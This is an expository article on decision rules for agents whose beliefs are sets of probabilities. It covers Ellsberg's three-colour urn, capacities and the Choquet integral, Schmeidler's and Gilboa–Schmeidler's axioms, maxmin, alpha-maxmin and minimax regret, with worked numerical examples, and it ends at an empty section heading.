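# Decision rules and dynamic consistency for agents whose beliefs are sets of probabilities

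## Background: beliefs without a single probability

Decision theory under ambiguity is the study of how an agent should choose when its beliefs do not assign a single probability to every relevant event. In the orthodox theory, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, the agent has a single probability distribution and picks the option with the highest expected value. Rival theories replace that distribution with a set of distributions, or with a measure of belief that does not add up the way probabilities do. Economists developed the best known of these theories in the late 1980s, largely to describe choices that the orthodox theory cannot. Philosophers and statisticians developed similar models because of concerns about evidence, and some artificial intelligence researchers now use sets of distributions for agents that must learn about environments too complicated for them to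 model exactly.

When an agent's beliefs are a set of distributions, choosing over time is harder than making a single choice. After the agent makes a plan, observes something and revises its beliefs, it may no longer want to carry out the plan.

### States, acts and expected utility

A state is a complete description of whatever the agent is uncertain about, and an event is a set of states. An act is an option described by the payoff, in utility, that it gives in each possible state. A bet that pays 1 if a die shows six is thus the act worth 1 in one state and 0 in the other five. A probability distribution p gives each state a non-negative number, and the numbers sum to 1. The expected utility of an act f under p weights each payoff by the probability of its state:

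E_p(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω), summing over all states ω.

For the bet on six with a fair die, this comes to 1/6. When the agent learns that an event E has occurred, it uses Bayes' rule to replace the probability of any event X with p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E). An agent that learns that the die shows an even number raises the probability of six from 1/6 to 1/3.

For an agent that acts repeatedly, the states are whole histories of observations, and their probabilities depend on what the agent does. A world model is one probability distribution over what the agent will observe, given what it does.

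The formulas don't specify where p comes from. Savage derived it from preferences. Daniel Ellsberg explains in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that the basic test of which of two events a person considers more likely is to ask which one the person would rather stake a prize on. Savage proved that if someone's choices among acts obey certain postulates, the resulting ordering of events has the properties of a probability ordering. So anyone who thinks a reasonable agent can do without a single probability must say which postulate the agent may break.

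### Why an agent might hold a set of world models

An agent's evidence may be too thin to pick out one distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. The agent knows that the first is fair and has seen it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, but knows nothing about the bias of the second. A single distribution gives heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins, for the second only because nothing favours either side. A set of distributions lets the agent hold the single value 1/2 for the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the second. Bayesians reply that conditional probabilities already capture the difference, since one more head barely changes the agent's belief about the first coin but changes its belief about the second considerably. That seems right, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer a bet on the first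 coin, though many people do prefer it.

Spreading probability evenly over whatever is unknown does not help much either, because the result depends on how the unknown is described. Suppose the agent knows only that a car travels at between 1 and 2 kilometres a minute. An even spread over speeds gives probability 1/2 to a speed below 1.5. An even spread over the time the car takes to travel a kilometre, which is the same information in another form, gives that event probability 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real example from climate modelling, where the two quantities are the rate at which ice falls in clouds and the time it stays there. The same entry notes that an agent may know the probabilities of two events without knowing how the events depend on each other. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the probability that both events occur can be anything from 0.3 to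 0.6, so any exact figure goes beyond the evidence.

More data will often correct for a badly chosen prior. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that in models with finitely many parameters, the prior's influence shrinks as the sample grows, and that a wrong model is the more serious problem. If the true environment is not among the hypotheses a Bayesian learner starts with, no amount of data will add it. The posterior then usually concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, meaning the one with the smallest average loss of log-probability per observation (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

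This can make the agent worse off as it sees more data. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) describes a learner that assumes a coin's probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.6. After a few tosses, its average estimate is close to the true value because it still mixes the two options. With more tosses, the estimate drifts to 0.6, and the learner's confidence in that wrong value grows exponentially. If the coin is fair and the learner starts out considering the two options equally likely, its first prediction is 0.45. After fifty heads and fifty tails, the odds for 0.6 over 0.3 are (8/7)^50, or nearly 800 to 1, and the prediction is almost 0.6, about twice as far from the true value as the first prediction.

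When two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, chance can make a Bayesian learner almost certain of either one. In an example from *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), the learner allows only the biases 0.2 and 0.8. If the coin is again fair, fifty-five heads in a hundred tosses is an unremarkable result, yet it produces odds of 4^10, about a million to one, in favour of 0.8. Forty-five heads would have made the learner just as sure of 0.2. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) adds, citing a result of Berk's, that when several approximations are equally good, the posterior can keep alternating between them forever.

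*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* says the effect of this on the quantities of scientific interest can range from non-existent to profound. It recommends checking the fitted model against the data by non-Bayesian means rather than trusting the posterior alone. Using a set of world models is thus one of several responses. It appeals most when the learner can never expect to write down the right model. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that an agent in the real world is always in that position, because the world is computationally more complex than anything the agent can specify, especially when it contains the agent itself. The post quotes Vanessa Kosoy, whose research agenda gave rise to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with sets of distributions: "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity."

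One reader objected in the comments on the post that a learner need not be able to compute a hypothesis in order to identify it. Suppose a learner must determine whether a black box reports the size of a graph's largest clique (a group of points all joined to one another) or of its largest independent set (a group with no two joined). Both are very hard to compute for large graphs, but one query is enough to tell them apart. If every pair of points in the graph is joined, the first answer is the number of points and the second is 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no class of hypotheses that one could both specify and feasibly learn is at all likely to contain an exact description of the universe. The objection shows that complexity alone is not the obstacle, but it does not make the true environment any more likely to be in the class.

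The same post gives an example that a set of probabilities seems to describe naturally. A coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times and tails eight times, with each block twice as long as the last. A learner that assumes independent tosses with an unknown bias ends every block assigning a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that will not occur in the next block, and it never improves. The share of heads never settles, but in the long run it stays between about 1/3 and 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the best description of a process whose frequencies keep varying within bounds may be just the bounds. A loose claim like this is easier to get right than a precise one, though a set can still leave out the truth.

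### The three-colour urn

Ellsberg's paper also contains the example on which most of the later debate turns. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls of two other colours in an unknown proportion, and someone draws one ball at random. In the variant that Epstein and Schneider (2002) use in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, the other colours are blue and green, and the agent considers every probability of blue from 1/6 to 1/2 admissible, as if it knew that between 15 and 45 of the balls are blue. Its beliefs are then the set of all distributions

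(p(red), p(blue), p(green)) = (1/3, b, 2/3 − b), with 1/6 ≤ b ≤ 1/2.

The agent can bet on one colour or on two, and a winning bet pays 1.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Green | Expected value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | b | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Red or green | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − b | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Blue or green | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

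An agent that ranks bets by their lowest expected value prefers red to blue (1/3 against 1/6) and blue-or-green to red-or-green (2/3 against 1/2). In both choices it takes the bet whose probability it knows.

No single distribution yields both preferences, whatever the size of the prize. To prefer red to blue, an expected-utility agent must have p(red) > p(blue). To prefer blue-or-green to red-or-green, it must have p(blue) + p(green) > p(red) + p(green), which simplifies to p(blue) > p(red). The agent with the set can hold both preferences because it evaluates blue at b = 1/6, where blue does worst, and red-or-green at b = 1/2, where red-or-green does worst. Ellsberg notes that an agent that looked only at worst payoffs would not show this pattern. It would be indifferent between all four bets, because each pays 0 at worst.

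These preferences violate the postulate that Savage called the sure-thing principle, which requires that the choice between two acts not depend on what they pay in states where both pay the same. Red and blue both pay 0 if the ball is green. If that common payoff is raised to 1, the bets become red-or-green and blue-or-green, so an agent that prefers red in the first pair should prefer red-or-green in the second. Ellsberg gives roughly this rationale for the principle. If a person would not prefer the second act on learning that the common state had not occurred, and would not prefer it on learning that the state had occurred (since the payoffs are then equal), the person has no reason to prefer it before learning which is true. One objection is that the payoff on green affects the two bets differently. Adding it to a bet on blue makes the agent's ignorance about the mixture irrelevant, because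 the blue and green balls together number exactly 60, whereas adding it to a bet on red makes that ignorance matter.

Many people do choose this way. Ellsberg reported that a number of thoughtful people, Savage among them, kept to choices that violated the postulates after reflection, while others, such as Paul Samuelson, sided with them. Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) ran a laboratory version with money prizes in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*. Of the 84 subjects with definite preferences, 54.8 per cent showed the pattern, 38.1 per cent made choices that fitted a single distribution, and 7.1 per cent preferred the unknown odds. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* (2021) found less ambiguity aversion, with about a third of subjects averse and 42 per cent neutral.

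According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt that such choices reveal imprecise beliefs. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet may have rigged it, and someone with precise probabilities who is used to being suspicious of such offers would make the same choices. Their explanation may be right about the subjects, but thin evidence and missing models are reasons to hold a set of probabilities regardless of how people bet in laboratories.

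### Exact terms

A *credal set* is the set of probability distributions an agent regards as admissible, and most authors take it to be closed and convex. A closed set contains its limit points, so every act has a lowest expected value within it. A convex set contains every mixture of its members. Adding these mixtures doesn't change an act's lowest expected value, because a mixture of two distributions gives the act an expected value between the ones they give it. The urn's credal set is the line segment from (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) to (1/3, 1/2, 1/6).

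The *lower expectation* of an act is its smallest expected value under any distribution in the credal set, and the *upper expectation* is its largest. For a bet that pays 1 if an event occurs and 0 otherwise, these are the event's lower and upper probabilities, which for blue are 1/6 and 1/2. Lower probabilities need not add up. Blue and green have lower probability 1/6 each, but blue-or-green has 2/3. Lower probability is an example of a capacity, a measure of belief that never decreases as the event gets larger but need not be additive.

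An *information structure* is a tree that specifies what the agent will have learned at each time. Formally, it is a sequence of partitions of the states, each at least as fine as the one before. In Epstein and Schneider's urn example, the agent learns only whether the ball is green at time 1 and learns its colour at time 2, so the tree first splits into {green} and {red, blue}.

*Dynamic consistency* means that a plan the agent judges best beforehand is still judged best after each observation the plan provides for. If two acts give the same outcome in every state outside an event E, and the agent may learn E and does not consider it impossible, then the agent must rank the two acts the same way before and after learning E. For example, an agent that initially prefers blue-or-green to red-or-green must still prefer it after learning that the ball is not green. Epstein and Schneider use a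 form suited to trees, in which the agent weakly prefers one act to another now if the two have given the same outcomes so far and the agent will weakly prefer the first at every point it may reach next.

*Consequentialism* means that an agent's choice after an observation does not depend on what would have happened had the observation been different. It is unrelated to the moral doctrine of the same name. If two acts pay the same in every state of E, an agent that has learned E is indifferent between them. For example, once it learns that the ball is not green, it must be indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on red-or-green. Dominiak and colleagues point out that an agent with the urn preferences above cannot satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism on this tree. This conflict is how an observation can lead an agent to abandon its plan.

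## Capacities and the Choquet integral

The urn's lower probabilities are not additive, so an agent cannot use them as ordinary probabilities. Choquet expected utility (CEU) is a rule for valuing acts with non-additive numbers like these. It uses only the numbers, which need not come from a credal set.

### The urn's capacity

Besides never decreasing as the event gets larger, a capacity v gives the impossible event 0 and the certain event 1. Write R, B and G for red, blue and green, and RB for "red or blue". The lowest probability of each event over the urn's credal set yields the capacity

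v(R) = 1/3, v(B) = v(G) = 1/6, v(RB) = v(RG) = 1/2, v(BG) = 2/3, v(RBG) = 1.

For instance, the probability of RB is 1/3 + b, which is smallest at b = 1/6. The capacity also determines the upper probabilities, because an event's highest probability is 1 minus the lowest probability of its complement. For blue, this is 1 − v(RG) = 1/2.

A capacity is convex if v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. Equivalently, adding a new state to an event raises the capacity at least as much as adding it to any subset of that event. Adding blue to the empty event raises the urn's capacity by 1/6, and adding blue to green raises it by 1/2. The increase is at least as large for the larger event in every other comparison too, so the urn's capacity is convex.

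The core of a capacity is the set of distributions that give every event at least the value the capacity gives it. In the urn, p(R) ≥ 1/3 and p(BG) ≥ 2/3 force p(R) to be exactly 1/3. The bounds on blue and green then let b range from 1/6 to 1/2. The core is therefore the credal set that the capacity came from, so the agent loses no information by keeping only the bounds on events.

This capacity also describes an agent who knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red, 15 are blue and 15 are green, and knows only that each of the other 30 is blue or green. Dividing by 90 gives masses of 1/3 on R, 1/6 on B, 1/6 on G and 1/3 on BG. The capacity of an event is the total mass on its subsets, which for RB is 1/3 + 1/6. A capacity built from non-negative masses in this way is called a belief function, the central concept in Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence.

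One can compute the masses for any capacity by starting with the single states and working up to larger events. An event's mass is its capacity minus the masses of all its proper subsets. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2012) explain in *When Is Ambiguity Attitude Constant?* that the capacity is a belief function exactly when none of these masses is negative. Convexity is a weaker condition. Suppose an agent knows only that no colour makes up more than half of the balls in a three-colour urn. Each single colour then has capacity 0 and each pair has capacity 1/2. This capacity is convex but is not a belief function, because the masses of the three pairs sum to 3/2, which leaves a mass of 1 − 3/2 = −1/2 on all three colours together.

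### Valuing an act

Multiplying each state's payoff by the state's capacity and adding up the results gives the wrong value even for an act that pays 1 whatever the colour. The sum is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3, though the agent is certain to receive 1. The Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s, avoids this problem as follows.

1. Rank the act's payoffs from best to worst.
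2. For each step down from one payoff to the next, multiply the size of the step by the capacity of the event that pays at least the higher of the two.
3. Add up these products, and add the lowest payoff, which the agent receives in any case.

If the payoffs are x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ, and A_k is the event that the act pays at least x_k, the value is

V(f) = (x₁ − x₂) v(A₁) + (x₂ − x₃) v(A₂) + … + (xₙ₋₁ − xₙ) v(Aₙ₋₁) + xₙ.

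Suppose an act pays 3 on blue, 1 on red and 0 on green. The step from 3 to 1 has size 2 and is weighted by the capacity of blue, 1/6, because only blue pays at least 3. This step contributes 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. The step from 1 to 0 has size 1 and is weighted by the capacity of red and blue together, 1/2, because both pay at least 1. This step contributes 1/2. The lowest payoff is 0 and adds nothing, so the act is worth 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6.

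Collecting the terms by payoff instead of by step gives an equivalent formula:

V(f) = Σ x_k [v(A_k) − v(A_{k−1})], with v(A₀) = 0.

The decision weight of each payoff is the amount by which the capacity rises when its states are added to all the better-paying ones. In the example, the weights are 1/6 for blue, 1/3 for red and 1/2 for green. Like probabilities, they are non-negative and sum to 1, but they depend on how the states are ranked by payoff. If the act paid 3 on green and 0 on blue, the weight of blue would be 1/2 instead of 1/6. When the capacity is additive, the weights are the same for every ranking and the rule reduces to expected utility.

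A bet that pays 1 on an event and 0 otherwise has only one step, so its value is the event's capacity. For the urn's four bets, these capacities equal the lowest expected values computed earlier, so CEU reproduces Ellsberg's choices. Barnett and Ding show this with the same capacity in *Expected Utility Maximization Under Weakened Assumptions Consistent with Behavioral Economics*.

### Schmeidler's axioms

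David Schmeidler derived the rule from preferences in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989). His acts give the agent, in each state, a lottery with known probabilities instead of a fixed prize. A half-and-half mixture of two acts then gives an even chance, in each state, of what either act would give there. Its payoff in utility is the average of theirs, state by state. Schmeidler assumes the following about the agent's preferences:

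- *Weak order.* The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers f to g and g to h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse.
- *Monotonicity.* If f gives something at least as good as g in every state, f is at least as good as g.
- *Nondegeneracy.* The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
- *Comonotonic independence.* If f, g and h are pairwise comonotonic and the agent prefers f to g, it also prefers any mixture of f with h to the same mixture of g with h.

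Two acts are comonotonic if no two states exist such that one act pays more in the first state than in the second, while the other pays more in the second than in the first. The act that pays 3 on blue, 1 on red and 0 on green is comonotonic with a bet on blue, but not with a bet on green. An act that pays the same in every state is comonotonic with every act.

Expected utility requires independence for all acts, and the urn example shows why an agent might reject this requirement. The agent prefers a bet on red, worth 1/3, to a bet on blue, worth 1/6. If each bet is mixed half and half with a bet on green, the preference reverses. The mixture of red and green pays 1/2 on either colour and is worth 1/2 × v(RG) = 1/4, while the mixture of blue and green is worth 1/2 × v(BG) = 1/3. Green hedges the bet on blue because the two colours always total 60 balls, but it does not hedge the bet on red.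 Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, give hedging as the intuitive objection to full independence.

Comonotonic acts rise and fall together, so mixing them offers no hedge of this kind. A single ranking of the states fits all the acts and their mixtures, so they share the same decision weights, and the value of a mixture is the average of the separate values. For example, the three-payoff act is worth 5/6 and a bet on blue is worth 1/6. Their half-and-half mixture pays 2 on blue, 1/2 on red and 0 on green, so it is worth 1.5 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 1/2, halfway between the two.

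Schmeidler proved that the axioms hold if and only if the agent maximises the Choquet integral of some utility function with respect to some capacity. The capacity is unique, and the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The formula arises roughly as follows. Acts that give the same lottery in every state are comonotonic, so the agent satisfies full independence among them, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the utility function. The capacity of an event is the value of a bet on it. Any other act is a sum of a constant and bets on the nested events A₁, A₂ and so on, each scaled by the size of its step. Bets on nested events are comonotonic, so their values add, and the sum is the Choquet integral.

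One may dislike using lotteries with known probabilities to derive a theory of beliefs. Gilboa derived the same rule without them, in Savage's setting. Derivations of this kind restrict the sure-thing principle. In Barnett and Ding's version, the principle applies only when all the acts involved are comonotonic. The bets on red and blue rank these colours in opposite orders, so they are not comonotonic, and Ellsberg's choices do not violate the restricted principle.

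None of these axioms requires the capacity to be convex. Schmeidler obtains convexity by adding uncertainty aversion, the axiom that an agent indifferent between two acts must like any mixture of them at least as much as either. The half-and-half mixture of a bet on A and a bet on B pays 1 where both events occur and 1/2 where only one does, so its value is [v(A or B) + v(A and B)]/2. The average value of the two bets is [v(A) + v(B)]/2. The capacity is therefore convex exactly when, for every A and B, the value of the mixture is at least this average.

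### The lowest expected value over the core

When the capacity is convex, the Choquet value of every act equals its lowest expected value over the core. A maxmin agent picks the act with the highest lower expectation, so a CEU agent with a convex capacity makes the same choices as a maxmin agent whose credal set is the core. For the act that pays 3 on blue, 1 on red and 0 on green, the expected value is 3b + 1/3. It is lowest at b = 1/6, where it equals 5/6, as before.

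Half of the proof works for every capacity. Under a distribution p, an act's expected value is

E_p(f) = (x₁ − x₂) p(A₁) + … + (xₙ₋₁ − xₙ) p(Aₙ₋₁) + xₙ,

which is the Choquet formula with p in place of v. If p is in the core, p(A_k) is at least v(A_k) for every k, so the expected value cannot be lower than the Choquet value.

We still need a distribution in the core under which the act's expected value equals its Choquet value. We order the states from best-paying to worst, breaking ties in any order, and let p\* give each state the amount by which it raises the capacity when it joins those before it. These probabilities are the decision weights. Under p\*, the probability of each of the nested events equals its capacity, so the act's expected value is its Choquet value.

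Convexity ensures that p\* is in the core. If we build up any event E by adding its states in the same order, each state joins a subset of the states it joined in the full ordering. By convexity, it raises the capacity by at most as much as it did in the full ordering, and that increase is its probability under p\*. Summing over the states of E gives v(E) ≤ p\*(E). Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021) rely on the same fact as a lemma: for a convex capacity, one distribution in the credal set attains the lower probability of every event in a nested chain.

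In the urn, the ranking blue, red, green gives p\* = (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) for red, blue and green. The six rankings produce only two distributions, which are the two ends of the credal set. An agent with a convex capacity can therefore find an act's lower expectation by sorting its payoffs, without searching the core. However, storing a capacity over 20 states takes more than a million numbers, one for almost every set of states, while a distribution takes only 19.

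### Credal sets that a capacity cannot capture

Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that the two rules differ in general. The lowest probabilities over a credal set need not form a convex capacity, and even when they do, the set may be smaller than the core.

The second possibility arises from ordinary knowledge. Suppose that an urn holds red, blue, green and yellow balls, and the agent knows only that there are at least as many red balls as blue ones. Its credal set consists of all distributions with p(red) ≥ p(blue). The only bound this puts on the probability of a single event is p(blue) ≤ 1/2. The corresponding capacity gives 1/2 to "not blue", 1 to the certain event and 0 to everything else. It is convex, but its core also contains distributions such as 0.1 for red, 0.4 for blue and 0.5 for green, which contradict what the agent knows.

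No capacity whose core contains the whole credal set can exclude the unwanted distributions, because such a capacity can give no event more than that event's lowest probability in the set. These extra distributions affect choice. An act that pays 2 on red, 0 on blue and 1 on the other colours has expected value 1 + p(red) − p(blue), which the agent knows to be at least 1, but its Choquet value is only 1/2.

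*2-monotone outer approximations of coherent lower probabilities* (Montes, Miranda and Vicig, 2018) gives an example in which the capacity formed by the lowest probabilities is not convex. There are four states, and the agent considers two distributions, (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2). Adding their mixtures makes the credal set convex and leaves all the lowest probabilities unchanged. The events {1, 3} and {2, 3} each have lowest probability 1/2. Their union also has 1/2, and their intersection, {3}, has 0. Convexity of the capacity would require 1/2 + 0 to be at least 1/2 + 1/2.

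Here the credal set is the core of its own capacity, so the bounds on events do identify it, but the Choquet integral still gives the wrong lower expectation. Consider an act that pays 1 in states 1 and 2, 2 in state 3 and 0 in state 4. Its expected value is 1 under every distribution in the set, but its Choquet value is 1 × 0 + 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. The act is the sum of a bet on {3} and a bet on {1, 2, 3}. The first bet does worst under (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and the second under (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), so the agent can hedge one against the other even though they are comonotonic. Comonotonic independence rules out any gain from such a hedge. This looks like a mistake for an agent that starts with a credal set, since no distribution it considers possible gives the act an expected value below 1.

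Montes and colleagues study how to replace such a set with one that contains it, is the core of a convex capacity, and adds as little imprecision as possible. In their example, one best replacement lowers the capacity of {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4} from 1/2 to 1/4. Another lowers two of these to 0.2 and the other two to 0.3, for the same total reduction. The act above is still worth only 1/2 under both. An agent that adopts a convex capacity for convenience may therefore have to choose arbitrarily between replacements and still undervalue some acts.

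### Capacities that express optimism

CEU also covers attitudes that maxmin excludes. Eichberger and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes seek ambiguity instead of avoiding it. Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2003), in *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind*, propose a simple family of capacities for such people. A neo-additive capacity starts from a single distribution π and two non-negative numbers, γ for pessimism and λ for optimism, whose sum is at most 1. If the agent rules out no state, every event A other than the impossible and the certain one has the capacity

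v(A) = λ + (1 − γ − λ) π(A),

and the Choquet value of an act is

V(f) = γ × (worst payoff) + λ × (best payoff) + (1 − γ − λ) × E_π(f).

This is expected utility when γ = λ = 0. When γ + λ = 1, it is the Hurwicz criterion, which depends only on the best and worst payoffs.

Suppose that π gives each colour in the three-colour urn probability 1/3, with γ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1. The act that pays 3 on blue, 1 on red and 0 on green has expected value 4/3 under π, so its Choquet integral is 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4/3 = 1.1. The capacity is not convex, since blue and green each have capacity 0.3 but blue-or-green has capacity 0.5, which is less than their sum. The equivalence with maxmin also fails. Every distribution in the core gives each colour at least 0.3, so the act's lowest expected value over the core is 1.2, not 1.1.

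The agent in this example gives too much weight to the best and worst payoffs when they are unlikely. If the best payoff has probability 0.01 under π, its decision weight is 0.106, and if the worst payoff has that probability, its weight is 0.306. Chateauneuf and colleagues intend the model to explain why people will bet on a large, improbable gain but refuse small risks.

Neo-additive capacities cannot explain Ellsberg's three-colour choices, however. Apart from the impossible and certain events, a neo-additive capacity ranks one event above another only if π does. An agent that prefers a bet on red to a bet on blue must therefore have π(R) > π(B), so it cannot prefer a bet on blue-or-green to a bet on red-or-green. The model captures a special concern with the best and worst payoffs, but it does not distinguish colours whose number of balls the agent knows from those whose number it does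 not.

A more general family can represent both. Eichberger and colleagues describe capacities, due to Jaffray and Philippe, that give weight α to a convex capacity and 1 − α to its upper probabilities. The Choquet value of an act is then α times its lowest expected value over the convex capacity's core plus (1 − α) times its highest. With the urn's capacity and α = 3/4, red has capacity 1/3 against 1/4 for blue, and blue-or-green has 2/3 against 7/12 for red-or-green, which is Ellsberg's pattern. The three-payoff act, whose expected value ranges from 5/6 to 11/6, is worth 13/12. The pattern persists for every α above 1/2, so an agent can put almost half the weight on the highest expected value and still prefer the bets whose probabilities it knows.

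## Decision rules for a set of probabilities

A capacity can lose information that a credal set contains, so many decision rules use the set directly. Each act has a range of expected values, and the agent needs a way to choose between acts whose ranges overlap. Some rules rank every pair of acts, while others leave some pairs unranked and only narrow down the options.

A small decision problem based on the three-colour urn distinguishes most of these rules. The agent can choose a bet that pays 1 on blue, a bet that pays 1 on green, or a sure 0.3. If b is the probability of blue, the bets have expected values b and 2/3 − b. Since b lies between 1/6 and 1/2, so does the expected value of each bet, but one falls as the other rises.

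### Maxmin

The maxmin value of an act f over a credal set C is its lower expectation:

V(f) = min E_p(f), over all p in C.

Both bets have the value 1/6, so a maxmin agent takes the sure 0.3. When C is the core of a convex capacity, the maxmin rule agrees with Choquet expected utility, but it also applies to closed, convex sets that are not the core of any capacity.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from six axioms. Five also appear in Schmeidler's theory: weak order, continuity, monotonicity, nondegeneracy and uncertainty aversion. The sixth, certainty independence, replaces comonotonic independence. It says that an agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers any mixture of f with a constant act to the same mixture of g with that act. This is weaker than comonotonic independence, because constant acts are comonotonic with every act. Gilboa and Schmeidler also find it more appealing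 than full independence, since people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than one with an arbitrary act and are less likely to reverse their preferences when the constant is mixed in.

The axioms hold if and only if the agent maximises V for some utility function and some closed, convex set C, and C is unique. Certainty independence implies that doubling an act's payoffs doubles its value, and that adding a constant to the payoffs adds the same constant to the value. Uncertainty aversion implies that the sum of two acts is worth at least as much as their separate values added together, as with the bets on blue and green. It follows by a geometric argument that, for each act, some distribution gives the act an expected value equal to its value for the agent, and gives every other act an expected value at least as high as that other act's value for the agent. These distributions,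 together with their mixtures and limits, make up C.

Maxmin is appealing because it guarantees that the chosen act f has an expected payoff of at least V(f) if the true distribution is in C. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares the problem to a game against nature, in which nature picks the distribution in C that gives the agent the lowest expected payoff. Maxmin is the agent's best strategy in that game. Its main weakness is that a single distribution at the edge of the set can determine the choice. A maxmin agent offered a sure 0.17 or the bet on blue takes the 0.17, although the bet has a higher expected payoff for 99 per cent of the probabilities of blue between 1/6 and 1/2.

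### Alpha-maxmin and the charge of pessimism

An agent with one of Jaffray and Philippe's capacities values an act at a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values. The alpha-maxmin rule, which goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, uses the same average with any credal set:

V(f) = α min E_p(f) + (1 − α) max E_p(f), over all p in C,

where α is a number from 0 to 1. Each bet in the urn problem is then worth α/6 + (1 − α)/2 = 1/2 − α/3. This exceeds 0.3 when α is below 0.6, so at that point the agent switches from the sure payment to a bet. The motive is descriptive: the rule allows for people who sometimes seek ambiguity, and α looks like a measure of their attitude to it.

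The main weakness of α-MEU is that choices don't determine α. Suppose α = 0.6. Every act's expected value is linear in b, which ranges from 1/6 to 1/2, so the weighted average of its worst and best values equals its expected value at b = 0.3 if the act does worst at the low end, and at b = 11/30 if it does worst at the high end. The agent therefore values every act exactly as a maxmin agent would if she considered only urns with 27 to 33 blue balls instead of 15 to 45. *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2021) shows in general which pairs of weights and sets yield the same choices. Apart from some special cases, we can infer from choices only whether α is above or below 1/2. This matters once the agent learns something, because two pairs that yield the same choices beforehand can yield different choices after updating.

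The same arithmetic supports a common defence of maxmin, that the pessimism comes from the choice of set. An agent that thinks taking the sure 0.3 is too cautious can ask whether it seriously thinks the urn might hold only 15 blue balls. If it narrows the set to between 28 and 32 blue balls, the lower expectation of each bet rises to 28/90, about 0.31, and the agent takes a bet while still following maxmin.

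Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, argue that maxmin is nevertheless an extreme attitude. They infer the set of probabilities from the agent's preferences. An agent unambiguously prefers f to g if it still finds f at least as good after mixing both acts, in any proportion, with any third act. They prove that this holds exactly when f's expected value is at least as high as g's under every distribution in a unique set. If the agent satisfies all the maxmin axioms except possibly uncertainty aversion, its value for an act lies between the act's lowest and highest expected values over that set. A maxmin agent values every act at the lowest.

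But this result cannot show that an agent is more cautious than its evidence warrants. The alpha-maxmin agent above, which has a weight of 0.6 and considers 15 to 45 blue balls possible, has an inferred set of 27 to 33, and it too values bets at the bottom of its inferred range. The charge of pessimism is stronger when the set comes from evidence. If an agent knows only that the urn holds 15 to 45 blue balls, it cannot rule out 15 just because it dislikes the resulting choice, so it must either accept the caution or use a different rule.

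### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage proposed judging an option by how far it falls short of the best one available. With a credal set, the largest regret an agent can have about f is

R(f) = max [best E_p(g) − E_p(f)], over all p in C,

where the best value is taken over every available option g. The agent picks the option with the smallest R. With one distribution, this is the same as maximising expected utility, because the best attainable value is a constant. With several, as Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, point out, the best attainable value varies with the distribution, and the rule can depart from maxmin.

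The sure 0.3 has a maximum regret of 0.2, reached when one of the bets is worth 1/2. The bet on blue has a maximum regret of 1/3, reached at b = 1/6, where the bet on green is worth 1/2. By symmetry, the bet on green also has a maximum regret of 1/3. The agent therefore takes the sure 0.3, as it would under maxmin. The result is different if the bet on green is not available.

| Option | Largest regret, all three available | Largest regret, without the bet on green |
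|---|---|---|
| Bet on blue | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Bet on green | 0.33 | not available |
| Sure 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Without the bet on green, the best alternative to blue at b = 1/6 is the sure payment, so an agent that bets on blue can fall short by only 0.3 − 1/6, and it now prefers blue. Adding the bet on green, which the agent will not take, makes it switch to the sure 0.3. Measuring regret against someone who knows the colour of the ball, rather than the urn's composition, changes the numbers but not these choices.

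The first column of the table shows why one might want such a rule, since an agent with all three options can miss out on more by betting on blue. The second column shows the appeal more directly, because the agent accepts a possible loss of 0.13 to avoid a possible loss of 0.20, whereas a maxmin agent considers only the bet's low value. But the dependence on a third option is a serious weakness. Anyone who can add the bet on green to the menu can change the agent's choice between the other two options, even though the bet gives the agent no new information about the urn. A planning agent also cannot compute a plan's value once and reuse it, because the plan's regret depends on the agent's other options.

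### The smooth model and variational preferences

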